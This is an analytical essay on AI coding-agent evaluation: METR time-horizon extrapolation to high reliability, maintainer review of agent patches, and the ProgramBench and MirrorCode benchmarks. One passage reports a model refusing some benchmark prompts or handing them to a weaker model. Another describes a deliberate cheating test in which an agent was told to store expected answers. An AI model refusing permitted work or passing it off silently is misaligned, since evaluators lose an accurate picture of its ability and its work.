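Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate stricter horizons from the 50% horizon. If an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work then has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because it has to get through both days.

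The chance of completing a task of length t is therefore 2^(−t/h), where h is again the 50% horizon. Setting this equal to a required reliability r and solving for t gives

horizon at reliability r = h × log₂(1/r).

The 80% horizon is a little under a third of the 50% horizon, because log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32. The 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, because log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145. An agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about 10 minutes at 99%. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten, so this agent's horizon at 99.9% would be about one minute.

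Ord checked the model against METR's published time horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Their ratio of 0.25 is lower than the predicted 0.32 but within the margin of error. Ord also fitted exponential curves to six agents' results and judged that they matched the data about as well as METR's logistic curves, with one parameter fewer. A plausible explanation is that a long task is a chain of steps and any failed step ruins the whole, so the chance of success shrinks by a constant factor with each step. That would mean agents seldom recover from their mistakes.

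### The same step with a logistic curve

METR's logistic curve gives a different answer, which depends on the gap between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons. At 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues summarised the typical gap as fivefold. Setting (1/4)^(1/β) to 1/5 gives

1/β = ln 5 / ln 4 = 1.161.

At 99% reliability, 1/p − 1 is 1/99, and (1/99)^1.161 is about 1/207. The 99% horizon is therefore a third as long as under the half-life model. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes.

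A small change in the gap makes a large difference to the 99% horizon. The table shows the results of the same steps for other gaps and for the Weibull curve, which generalises the half-life model by letting the failure rate rise or fall during a task.

| Curve | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon if the 50% horizon is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
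| Half-life | 1/3.1 | 1/69 | 10 minutes |
| Logistic, fourfold gap | 1/4 | 1/99 | 7 minutes |
| Logistic, fivefold gap | 1/5 | 1/207 | 3.5 minutes |
| Logistic, sixfold gap | 1/6 | 1/380 | 1.9 minutes |
| Logistic, tenfold gap | 1/10 | 1/2,060 | 21 seconds |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 1/6.6 | 1/1,160 | 37 seconds |

Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is roughly ten times its 80% horizon, which would put its 99% horizon at about 20 seconds. That figure is hard to take literally for a model that often completes eight-hour engineering problems. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the 50% and 80% horizons had previously moved together, and reports a suggestion that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures. METR's own analysis lends this some support, since reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If one curve made both maximum changes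 for Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon.

Revisions to a single model's figures have a similar effect. METR's original horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% reliability and 15 minutes at 80%, which imply a 99% horizon of about 38 seconds. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's March 2026 values, about 55 and 20 minutes, which imply a 99% horizon of almost two minutes. The extrapolated horizon tripled even though the 50% horizon barely changed.

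### Why neither 99% figure is a measurement

A logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, and tasks of every length affect both. METR acknowledges in its January note that an agent's 80% horizon can therefore fall because the agent has improved on much harder tasks. In a later note on modelling choices, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons after changing every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on easy tasks had been making the curve shallower. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. By the same formula, the 99% horizon would rise from about 20 seconds to nearly four minutes.

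A few hard tasks can also shift the fitted curve. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet its official 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The model had failed every task between two and four hours long, which pulled the whole curve down. At the time, the suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long.

To measure a 99% horizon directly, evaluators would need many short tasks, because those are the tasks on which an agent might succeed 99 times in 100. METR estimates that they would need about 300 highly diverse tasks for each band of task lengths. The rule of three gives the same number for 99% reliability. METR's whole suite has 228 tasks, ranging in length from one second to 30 hours.

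Those 300 tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them rejected correct solutions, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero. METR therefore wants well under 1% of the labels to be wrong. It is hard to produce that many tasks with so few faults, and METR notes that very short tasks are harder to design and to time reliably.

The task lengths also contain errors. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. If a six-hour task is listed as taking one hour, agents' failures on it count as failures on a one-hour task, which makes the curve shallower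 and lowers the high-reliability horizons. METR's rough correction would raise 80% horizons by about 20%, but METR can't rule out any increase from zero to 50%.

Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty in the range where recent models' 99% horizons would lie. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50%, the 99% horizon would be 10 minutes under the half-life model and 3.5 minutes under the fivefold gap. Both estimates fall within the flat range, where a slight change in the success rate would change the horizon greatly.

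METR declines to report a 99% horizon for reasons like these, but it expects the true one to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons. If so, the 99% horizon is short but growing quickly, and when it reaches a useful length depends on how long that growth continues.

### Whether newer data support a constant failure rate

Ord abandoned the constant failure rate within a year, when *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that fitted Weibull curves. In these curves, the failure rate falls as a task goes on if the shape parameter, k, is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, and most were near 0.6. Compared with the half-life model, this means higher success rates on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and lower ones on shorter tasks. The 99% horizon would therefore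 be less than the 1/69 of the 50% horizon that the half-life model gives. But the Weibull and logistic curves fit the data about equally well, and Ord gives an example in which their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. He concluded that horizons at that level are "deeply uncertain".

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a curve with k below 1 even if the agent does not become less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its average success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks, 58% on two-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour tasks. An agent with a single half-life and the same 73% success rate on one-hour tasks would succeed on only 8% of eight-hour tasks. The mixture makes the failure rate seem to fall with task length, although it is constant within every task. Ord had raised this possibility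 in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the problem is general. A logistic horizon curve with β below 1, however precisely measured, is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help tell these cases apart. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that two separate runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of an equally hard two-hour task succeeds. If the rate falls during a task, the single run has to be longer than two hours to be as risky as the two short runs, and if the rate rises, it has to be shorter.

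The test showed no evidence of a falling rate for any model in METR's published runs. For five leading models in the original version of the data, pairs of runs from different batches suggested a rising rate. In the newer version, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao also cites an analysis of how often four runs of a task all succeed. If the rate were constant, the 50% horizon for four successes would be a quarter of the horizon for one, but on average it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 or 2.4.

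These results don't establish a rising rate either. The test assumes that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one, and METR's data can't show whether that is true. The results could also look this way if human time is only a loose measure of difficulty. Experiments that follow agents step by step address the question more directly. In tests that *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes, earlier errors made later errors more likely in models that answered without reasoning first. In its reasoning mode, the Qwen3 model was still about as accurate at the hundredth step. A single law therefore seems unlikely to fit all agents, and the half-life formula is best treated as a rule of thumb for tasks near the 50% horizon.

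The repeated runs also show that much of the unreliability depends on which task an agent gets. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs on equally long tasks were independent. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users could therefore avoid many of the failures if they could recognise in advance the tasks that an agent consistently fails.

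### Whether people reach 99%

People fail at these tasks too, so a 99% standard might make agents look further from human ability than they are. The professionals in the original study succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the longer tasks, and in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at the steps of 30 seconds or less. With a 99% success rate on those short steps, they would have failed two or three times instead of 13.

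The best agents have overtaken humans on the 50% time horizon. Ord reads METR's results as showing that people succeed on 50% of tasks that take about an hour and a half, and on somewhat over 20% of tasks that take 12 hours. Opus 4.6 has a fitted success rate of 50% at 12 hours. The comparison is rough because the model was tested on a larger suite of tasks, but it shows that a low 99% horizon doesn't by itself make an agent less reliable than a person.

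Extrapolating to 99% reliability shortens the horizon even more for people than for agents. Ord gives a Weibull shape of about 0.37 for the human results. If the 50% horizon is an hour and a half, that curve implies a 99% horizon of about 0.06 seconds. Professionals can obviously do some longer tasks reliably, so the extrapolation is not credible for people or for agents.

The human success rates also don't fairly reflect how people perform at work. METR asked its professionals to work as fast as they could on unfamiliar problems, and its January note says that they often failed for reasons unrelated to the tasks. To choose a ceiling for its curves, METR drew on research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. If so, people can reach 99% reliability on simple steps, but there is no reason to expect anyone to complete a day's unfamiliar engineering that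 reliably on the first try.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to use 99% reliability as a measure of human-level ability. But a job that requires 99% reliability still requires it, and organisations have ways to reach it with people who are individually less reliable. If an engineer's work is right 95% of the time, and a reviewer catches four out of five of the errors for the engineer to correct, 99% of the finished work is right. The same reviewer would improve an agent's work equally if the agent had the same success rate and its errors were as easy to spot. In autonomous AI R&D, however, another AI system would have to do the reviewing, and reliability wouldn't improve if it missed the same errors as the first.

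## Patches that pass the tests and still cannot be merged

Software projects rarely accept a change just because it passes their tests. On an open-source project, whose code is public, a contributor submits a change, or patch, in a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads the patch before merging it into the main code. Maintainers want the patch to work, but also to include tests and documentation, follow the project's conventions and reuse existing code.

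Most coding benchmarks leave out this review. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects, and an agent resolves an issue if its patch passes a set of tests. A reviewer may still find that the patch makes the program do the wrong thing, or that the program works correctly but its code is now harder to read, check or change. Better tests could catch more of the incorrect behaviour, but they would miss most of the problems with code quality.

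### One agent's patches under review

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared test results with human review on 18 real issues, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and 3 from the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The issues had taken maintainers 20 minutes to four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the maintainers' tests. Its success rate on those tests was 38% (±19 points). METR's staff then read one patch for each of 15 issues and judged that none was ready to merge.

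| Fault | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Inadequate tests | 10 | 4 |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other problems of code quality | 7 | 2 |

Every patch had at least three of these faults. Faults of form were about as common in the patches that passed as in those that failed, although four patches are too few to show much.

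One of the four patches added a function for slicing text without cutting an emoji in half. It passed all 26 of the maintainers' test cases and behaved like the human-written version. But the agent had ignored an existing function that counts characters, added redundant type checks, and written inadequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it. Another patch had a functional bug. Hypothesis lets users specify how to generate test data for a type, but the agent's code ignored that setting for one kind of type. METR estimated that fixing the bug and adding the missing tests and documentation would take 20 minutes, so functional bugs don't necessarily take much longer to fix than problems with code quality.

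The average repair would have taken 42 minutes, or 26 minutes for patches that had passed the tests. METR notes that 26 minutes is about a third of the time the maintainers needed to do the work themselves. An agent can therefore save a person a good deal of work even if none of its patches are ready to merge. METR made these rough estimates by comparing each patch with the maintainer's finished version. Without that version, a reviewer would also have to find out what was wrong, and any estimate of the time needed to make a patch fully correct should include that work.

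### What maintainers accept

In a larger follow-up study, METR (2026) had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 patches that five AI models had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without knowing which patches came from people. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had already merged all of them.

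To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. The adjusted scores were still 24 percentage points below the models' test scores on average, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

The adjustment could be wrong in either direction. If maintainers accept some bad patches by chance, the adjusted AI scores are too high. If they accepted some of the human patches because they recognised them from their projects' history, the 68% is too high and the adjusted AI scores are too low. Fussy reviewers don't seem to explain the gap, however. METR also counted the patches that maintainers rated as at least about 80% of the way to being mergeable, a level that about 85% of the human patches reached. By this looser standard,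 the AI scores were still about half the test scores.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI warns that tests from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one specific change. METR's maintainers checked a small set of patches that had failed the SWE-bench tests and found this problem in only 1 of 27 issues, so it could offset little of the gap.

The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional errors in the patches that passed. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were now due only to code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

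METR found only weak evidence that the gap was widening. Adjusted acceptance rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). The difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that had led the field at their release. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

The choice of grader also changes the time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests, but only about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length. A sixfold gap is about 2.6 doublings, so if the ratio stayed constant, the horizon for mergeable work would trail the published one by about a year and a half at the 207-day doubling time in METR's original study, or by nine or ten months at the more recent doubling time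 of 3.6 months.

The number of patches that real projects merge can be a misleading measure of quality because it may depend on the projects' history with agents, a problem that blind review avoids. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow code, found that the best predictor of a merge was how the project had treated agents' earlier pull requests. It detected no difference between merged and rejected fixes in their tests or in the measurements that came with them.

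### Benchmarks that grade mergeability

Several benchmarks have since tried to include the maintainer's judgement in the score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin and so has a commercial interest in how agents rank. More than 20 open-source developers built 150 tasks from projects they maintain. For each task, they listed blocking criteria, which a patch must meet before they would merge it, and lesser criteria such as readability. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets.

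The grading covers things that ordinary tests miss, such as whether a patch changes more code than necessary and whether the agent's own tests fail, as they should, on the original, faulty code. A language model judges qualities like whether the code follows the project's conventions.

Some blocking criteria concern only how the code is written. In one task, the agent has to create a function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The user sees the right text, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will end up in a different place from the rest.

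Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria than the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, down from 54.6%, and GPT-6 Astra scores 42.8%, down from 53.3%. The open-weight model Kimi K3 fell much further, from 44.2% to 17.7%.

These scores are averages, not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an independent description of the previous version, notes that Cognition reports a pass rate separately. Since a failed patch scores zero and a passing one scores at most 100%, the average score can't exceed the pass rate. Opus 5.5 must therefore have met every blocking criterion in at least 45.5% of its attempts.

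Many of the new criteria concern how the code behaves. Cognition groups some of them under "thoroughness", meaning conditions an agent should infer from the request and the existing code. If a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a parallel part, a thorough agent fixes both. Tests written for the reported bug could miss the other one. The standard is also stricter than ordinary practice, and some human patches that maintainers accepted would probably fail it. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the patch the project merged, and Cognition's audits often found overlooked edge cases in the merged versions.

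*Senior SWE-Bench*, built by the data company Snorkel AI with university researchers, separates quality from correct behaviour more clearly by reporting two rates for the same attempts. The basic solve rate is the share of attempts whose patch behaves correctly. The "tasteful" solve rate is the share whose patch also passes quality checks, including one in which two language models compare it with an expert's solution. The bar for that comparison is low, roughly anything better than a D on a school grading scale. The last column below is the tasteful rate divided by the basic rate.

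| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate | Share of working patches that also pass on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |

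The tasteful rate has more than doubled in both model families. The share of working patches with acceptable quality rose from about 40% to more than 60%, but most of that gain came early and there has been no clear trend since. Behaviour is still a larger problem than quality, as Opus 5.5 fails on behaviour in 38% of its attempts and on quality alone in another 22%.

### Code that becomes harder to extend

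Grading one patch at a time can miss problems that build up over many changes. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs from scratch and then repeatedly extend their own code. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives new requirements and its existing code, but no record of its earlier reasoning. One problem begins with a tool for searching Python files and later adds other programming languages. An agent that wrote the first version for Python alone may have to rewrite much of it.

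The researchers measured two faults of form. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match a list of wasteful patterns. Structural erosion measures how far a program's complexity is concentrated in a few tangled functions. Each function has a mass of

C × √L,

where L is its number of lines and C is its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it, which grows with every branch. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with C above 10. A 100-line function with a complexity of 20 has a mass of 200, the same as ten 25-line functions with a complexity of 4 put together. A program made up of those eleven functions has an erosion of 0.5.

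Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages by adding a nearly identical pair of branches for each new option. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code, compared with 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects, and verbosity averaged 0.44, compared with 0.19. The human projects also deteriorated more slowly, but that comparison is less reliable because each stage adds a feature to a small new program, whereas the researchers followed the human projects through commits, which can be much smaller changes to much larger programs.

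Agents often got the main features right but rarely the whole program. GPT-5.5, the best model in the study, passed the core-feature tests at 67% of stages, all the new tests at 28%, and all the tests, including those from earlier stages, at 15%. No agent completed every stage of any problem. From the first stage to the last, the average pass rate on core tests fell from 65% to 36%, and the cost per stage more than doubled. Poorly structured code may have contributed, but the later requirements may also have been harder. The study did not test agents on the same late stages starting from well-structured code.

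Newer models write tidier code but don't complete many more stages. On the November 2026 leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra had a verbosity of 0.16, below the human average, and an erosion of 0.56. It got 16% of stages fully correct, the highest rate on the leaderboard.

### Whether clearer instructions would fix the faults

Human contributors usually get comments from a maintainer and a chance to revise, while the agents in these studies got one attempt and often had to guess what reviewers wanted. METR therefore doesn't claim that its results show a limit on what agents can do, and thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the problems of form.

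The best support for this view comes from Henry Ehrenberg's July 2026 talk on *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), the Snorkel AI benchmark he leads. At the time, no agent had produced an acceptable patch for about half of the 100 tasks. With substantially more guidance, agents solved all but about five. The agents evidently had much of the skill they needed but lacked knowledge that the experts who wrote the guidance could supply. However, the guidance covered how to solve the tasks as well as what good code looks like, so it went beyond stating the review standards.

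Telling agents the standards has been less effective. In 2025, METR instructed the agent to run any automatic style checks in the project, yet 11 of the 15 patches had formatting, style-check or type errors. FrontierCode's prompts include each project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, but agents still fail on points the guidelines don't specify, such as how to print the later lines of a warning.

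Orlanski and colleagues tested the objection by telling three models which kinds of verbose and over-engineered code to avoid. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, while each stage cost 11% more. Simple instructions can therefore remove many faults in how code is written at little extra cost. But for two of the three models, the code still got worse from stage to stage, even though it started out better.

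Correctness did not improve either. GPT-5.5 passed all the tests at 9% of stages with the new instructions, down from 15%, and the average drop across the three models was 2.4 points. If tangled code had caused most of the failures at later stages, cleaner code should have reduced them. Either the damage from tangled code takes more than eight stages to show, or focusing on style led the agents to make more functional errors.

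There is other evidence that extra requirements can make agents worse at writing code that works. *Constraint decay* (2026), a study of backend code for web applications, compared loosely specified tasks with tasks that also prescribed the code's structure. The more capable agents' pass rate on the checks was 30 percentage points lower on the fully specified versions. The leading causes of error were functional bugs, such as incorrect database queries.

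None of these studies tested the obvious remedy of giving the agent a reviewer's comments and letting it try again. A maintainer who already knows the project could often do this with little effort. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes research in which most human interventions on agents' pull requests were guidance of this sort, such as enforcing a project's conventions or explaining its context.

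Faults of form, such as missing documentation or untidy code, may matter less in AI research than in the projects METR studied. Stdlib-js and Hypothesis have hundreds of contributors and unusually strict standards, while many research scripts serve one experiment and are never extended. METR thinks it possible but somewhat unlikely that AI systems, with their speed and memory, will need less documentation and tidiness than people do, since documentation and tidy code help any large project grow. Training systems and shared research tools are large projects too. Even in a script that runs only once, a functional fault can produce a wrong result.

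## Rebuilding whole programs in ProgramBench and MirrorCode

In ProgramBench and MirrorCode, two benchmarks from 2026, the agent has to write a whole program instead of patching part of one that already works. It must copy the behaviour of an existing program that it can run but not read. John Yang, who co-created ProgramBench, told Snorkel AI that models had become so good at resolving single issues that the question was now whether they could put together a large application.

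Both benchmarks test only whether the rebuilt program behaves like the original, so the problem of patches that work but break a project's conventions doesn't arise here. Even so, results have varied widely. Claude Opus 4.7 completely rebuilt none of ProgramBench's 200 programs but solved 56% of MirrorCode's tasks.

### Two thresholds in ProgramBench

Yang and colleagues took their 200 programs from open-source projects on GitHub. The smallest has 212 lines of code, the median 8,635 and the largest 2.7 million. The programs include the database SQLite, the video converter FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. The agent chooses the language and structure of its own version and works without internet access.

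Another AI agent wrote the 248,853 tests. It ran each original program on many inputs, recorded the results, and kept adding tests to reach code that earlier ones had missed. Each program has between 224 and 14,645 hidden tests, with a median of 770.

A program is fully resolved if the agent's version passes every test, and almost resolved if it passes at least 95%. The lower threshold allows up to 38 failures on a program with the median number of tests, 11 on the program with the fewest and 732 on the program with the most.

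When ProgramBench came out in May 2026, none of the nine models tested had fully resolved a program. Opus 4.7 had the highest almost-resolved rate, at 3%, and six of the nine had a rate of zero. About a week later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fully resolved its first program. It did so at two reasoning settings, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other (Lieret, 2026, *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*).

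Later models have made modest progress at the strict threshold. Vals AI, an independent tester, lists a score of 7.00% (±1.81 points) for Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model released after the benchmark, which places it third among 66 models. Fully resolving 14 of 200 programs would give exactly that score and standard error. A second-hand copy of a results table from October 2026 shows an almost-resolved rate of 70.5%. If that figure is right, agents that fully resolve few programs look close to mastering the benchmark when the threshold is lowered from 100% to 95%.

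Some scores may also partly reflect the work of a model other than the one named. In outside tests, Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, refused some prompts or passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's fallback rate on ProgramBench was 100%.

A strict threshold would be unfair if the tests covered behaviour that no agent could reasonably discover. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used a command or option missing from the documentation, though critics have since pointed to tested commands that the supplied documents leave out. Even a documented option can behave oddly for one value, which an agent can discover only by trying that value.

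### How many mistakes lie behind the failed tests

One mistake can cause many tests to fail. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) traced two such mistakes in agents' attempts at gomplate, a ProgramBench program that fills in text templates. Gomplate's many built-in functions are arranged in groups. In one case, GPT-5.5 obtained the complete list of groups at its fourth step but never mentioned six of them again in the remaining 25 steps. Its finished program lacked all six, which caused 126 tests to fail.

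A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, read the correct definition of a function that generates sequences of numbers. About 50 steps later, it wrote the function with the wrong input and output types. It repeated the error through five rewrites without looking at the documentation again, and as a result 25 of the 43 tests for that function failed.

To repair the first program, the agent would have to write six groups of functions. The second might need only a few changed lines. The number of failed tests therefore doesn't measure how many mistakes the agent made or how much work the repair would take. Yang and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed doesn't reliably match the share of a program that works.

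Both agents had seen the information they needed and failed to use it. Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by splitting the job between two agents. The first only studies the original program and writes a specification, with headings such as error messages, output format and edge cases. The second writes the code from that specification. Over all 200 programs, this raised the test pass rates of four models by 6.9% to 21.3%. The models had evidently failed some tests because they explored the original program poorly, although a higher pass rate does not necessarily mean more finished programs.

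Agents also stopped early. ProgramBench allowed six hours and 1,000 steps per program, but in 98.1% of runs the agent chose to submit its work before reaching either limit. GPT-5.4 made an average of 16 calls per program, at a cost of 33 cents, and typically wrote nearly all its code in a single step. In 39.5% of its runs, it never modified an existing file. Opus 4.7 cost more, but still only $3.81 per program. Because agents left most of their allowance unused, a larger one would have made little difference. The score of zero at release reflects what agents submitted when they could choose when to stop, and it may understate what they could have done if something had kept them working.

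### MirrorCode's budgets and scores

Agents spend far more on each attempt in MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR and released in June 2026. Its 25 target programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography, compression and bioinformatics. One run on one of the largest programs cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human help. Many other software benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task.

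Epoch AI counts a MirrorCode task as solved only if the agent's program prints exactly the same text as the original on every test. Unlike in ProgramBench, the agent can see most of the tests, and it can check its program against them at any time and then keep working. An average of 34% are hidden so that an agent can't succeed by storing the expected answers in a table. Epoch AI also explicitly instructed an agent to cheat, and no attempt succeeded with the current set-up.

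In the original study, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every model reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, but none rebuilt any large ones. The models had improved quickly, though. Epoch AI estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored only about 30%, solving only simpler programs such as a calendar utility.

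Failed attempts typically passed 90% or more of the tests. With a threshold of 90%, most of them would have counted as successes, and the three models' scores of 56%, 44% and 32% would have been much closer together. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and that four more got above 99%. Lowering the threshold even slightly, to 99%, would therefore raise the count from 17 programs (68%) to 21 (84%). Both shares are higher than Opus 4.7's solve rate because a program counts if even one run succeeds.

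Epoch AI also maintains a leaderboard for newer models, but its scores aren't comparable with those in the original study. The leaderboard leaves out the small programs and has different limits on time and tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes).

| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode, original study | MirrorCode, leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 25 | 15, all medium or large |
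| Programming language | Agent's choice | Six set languages for small and medium programs | Two set languages, generally Go and Ada |
| Tests the agent can see | None | About two thirds | About two thirds |
| Limits per attempt | 1,000 steps and 6 hours | 1 billion tokens, except for large programs; no time limit | 10 billion tokens and 7 days |

The choice of programs alone could change a score greatly. Suppose a model solves all ten small programs on every attempt and averages 56% over all 25, with each program weighted equally. The same model would average 27% on the other 15. The larger token allowance should raise scores on medium programs. The time limit could matter for large programs, since it would have ended the 19-day run after little more than a third of its length. A difference between a score in the original study and a later leaderboard score is therefore weak evidence of progress.

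### One failed test in gotree

The best-known result from MirrorCode concerns gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go code. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI assistance would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. Even if the engineer needed only two 40-hour weeks, the model's cost would be about $3 per hour of human work replaced.

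The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, or 99.95%. The remaining test covers an edge case in a niche command for changing date annotations. Gotree could have failed another 99 tests and still counted as almost resolved under ProgramBench's 95% threshold, but it doesn't meet MirrorCode's threshold for a solved task. Epoch AI still presents it as solved in its main account, and explains in a note that the program strictly falls short but is "near-perfect". Clark likewise describes gotree as reimplemented.

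A biologist who never uses the command for changing date annotations would be unaffected, but someone who runs it automatically on thousands of files might get wrong output without noticing. Unlike the benchmark's makers, a customer who had commissioned the program could not look up which test failed.

The strict threshold can also count harmless differences as failures. The original program defines the right answer, so an agent that fixed a bug covered by one of the tests would fail. Few people replacing an old program want to keep its bugs, so full correctness in these benchmarks is sometimes stricter than what a user would require.

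Several of the best versions seem to have stopped at the same place. If they all failed on the same edge case, more attempts would help less than if failures were random, because each new attempt would probably fail on it too.

### What the last tests cost

We can't tell from the gotree result how much it would cost to pass the last test, because it gives only one data point, with one failure left after $251. The table shows three simple assumptions that fit this point. Each gives a different cost for reducing the expected number of failures from 1 to 0.1, at which an agent would pass all the tests in about nine of ten attempts.

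| How failures decline with spending | Further spending needed |
|---|---|
| Every test costs the same amount to pass | 11 cents |
| Every tenfold cut in failures costs the same amount | $76 |
| Failures fall in inverse proportion to spending | $2,260 |

Under the first assumption, each test costs the same to fix, so $251 for 2,000 tests is about 13 cents per test. Under the second, each tenfold cut in failures costs the same. Going from 2,001 failures to one takes about 3.3 tenfold cuts, so each costs about $76. Under the third, each tenfold cut requires ten times the total spending, as in the worst-case bound for software defects.

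Total costs and final scores aren't enough to tell which of these assumptions is right. Researchers would have to count failures repeatedly during the same run, and continue many runs past the point where the agent would have stopped. Comparing models that spend different amounts doesn't help, because the models also differ in price and ability. In ProgramBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost seven times as much per program as Opus 4.7 and "almost resolved" fewer programs. In MirrorCode, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1.

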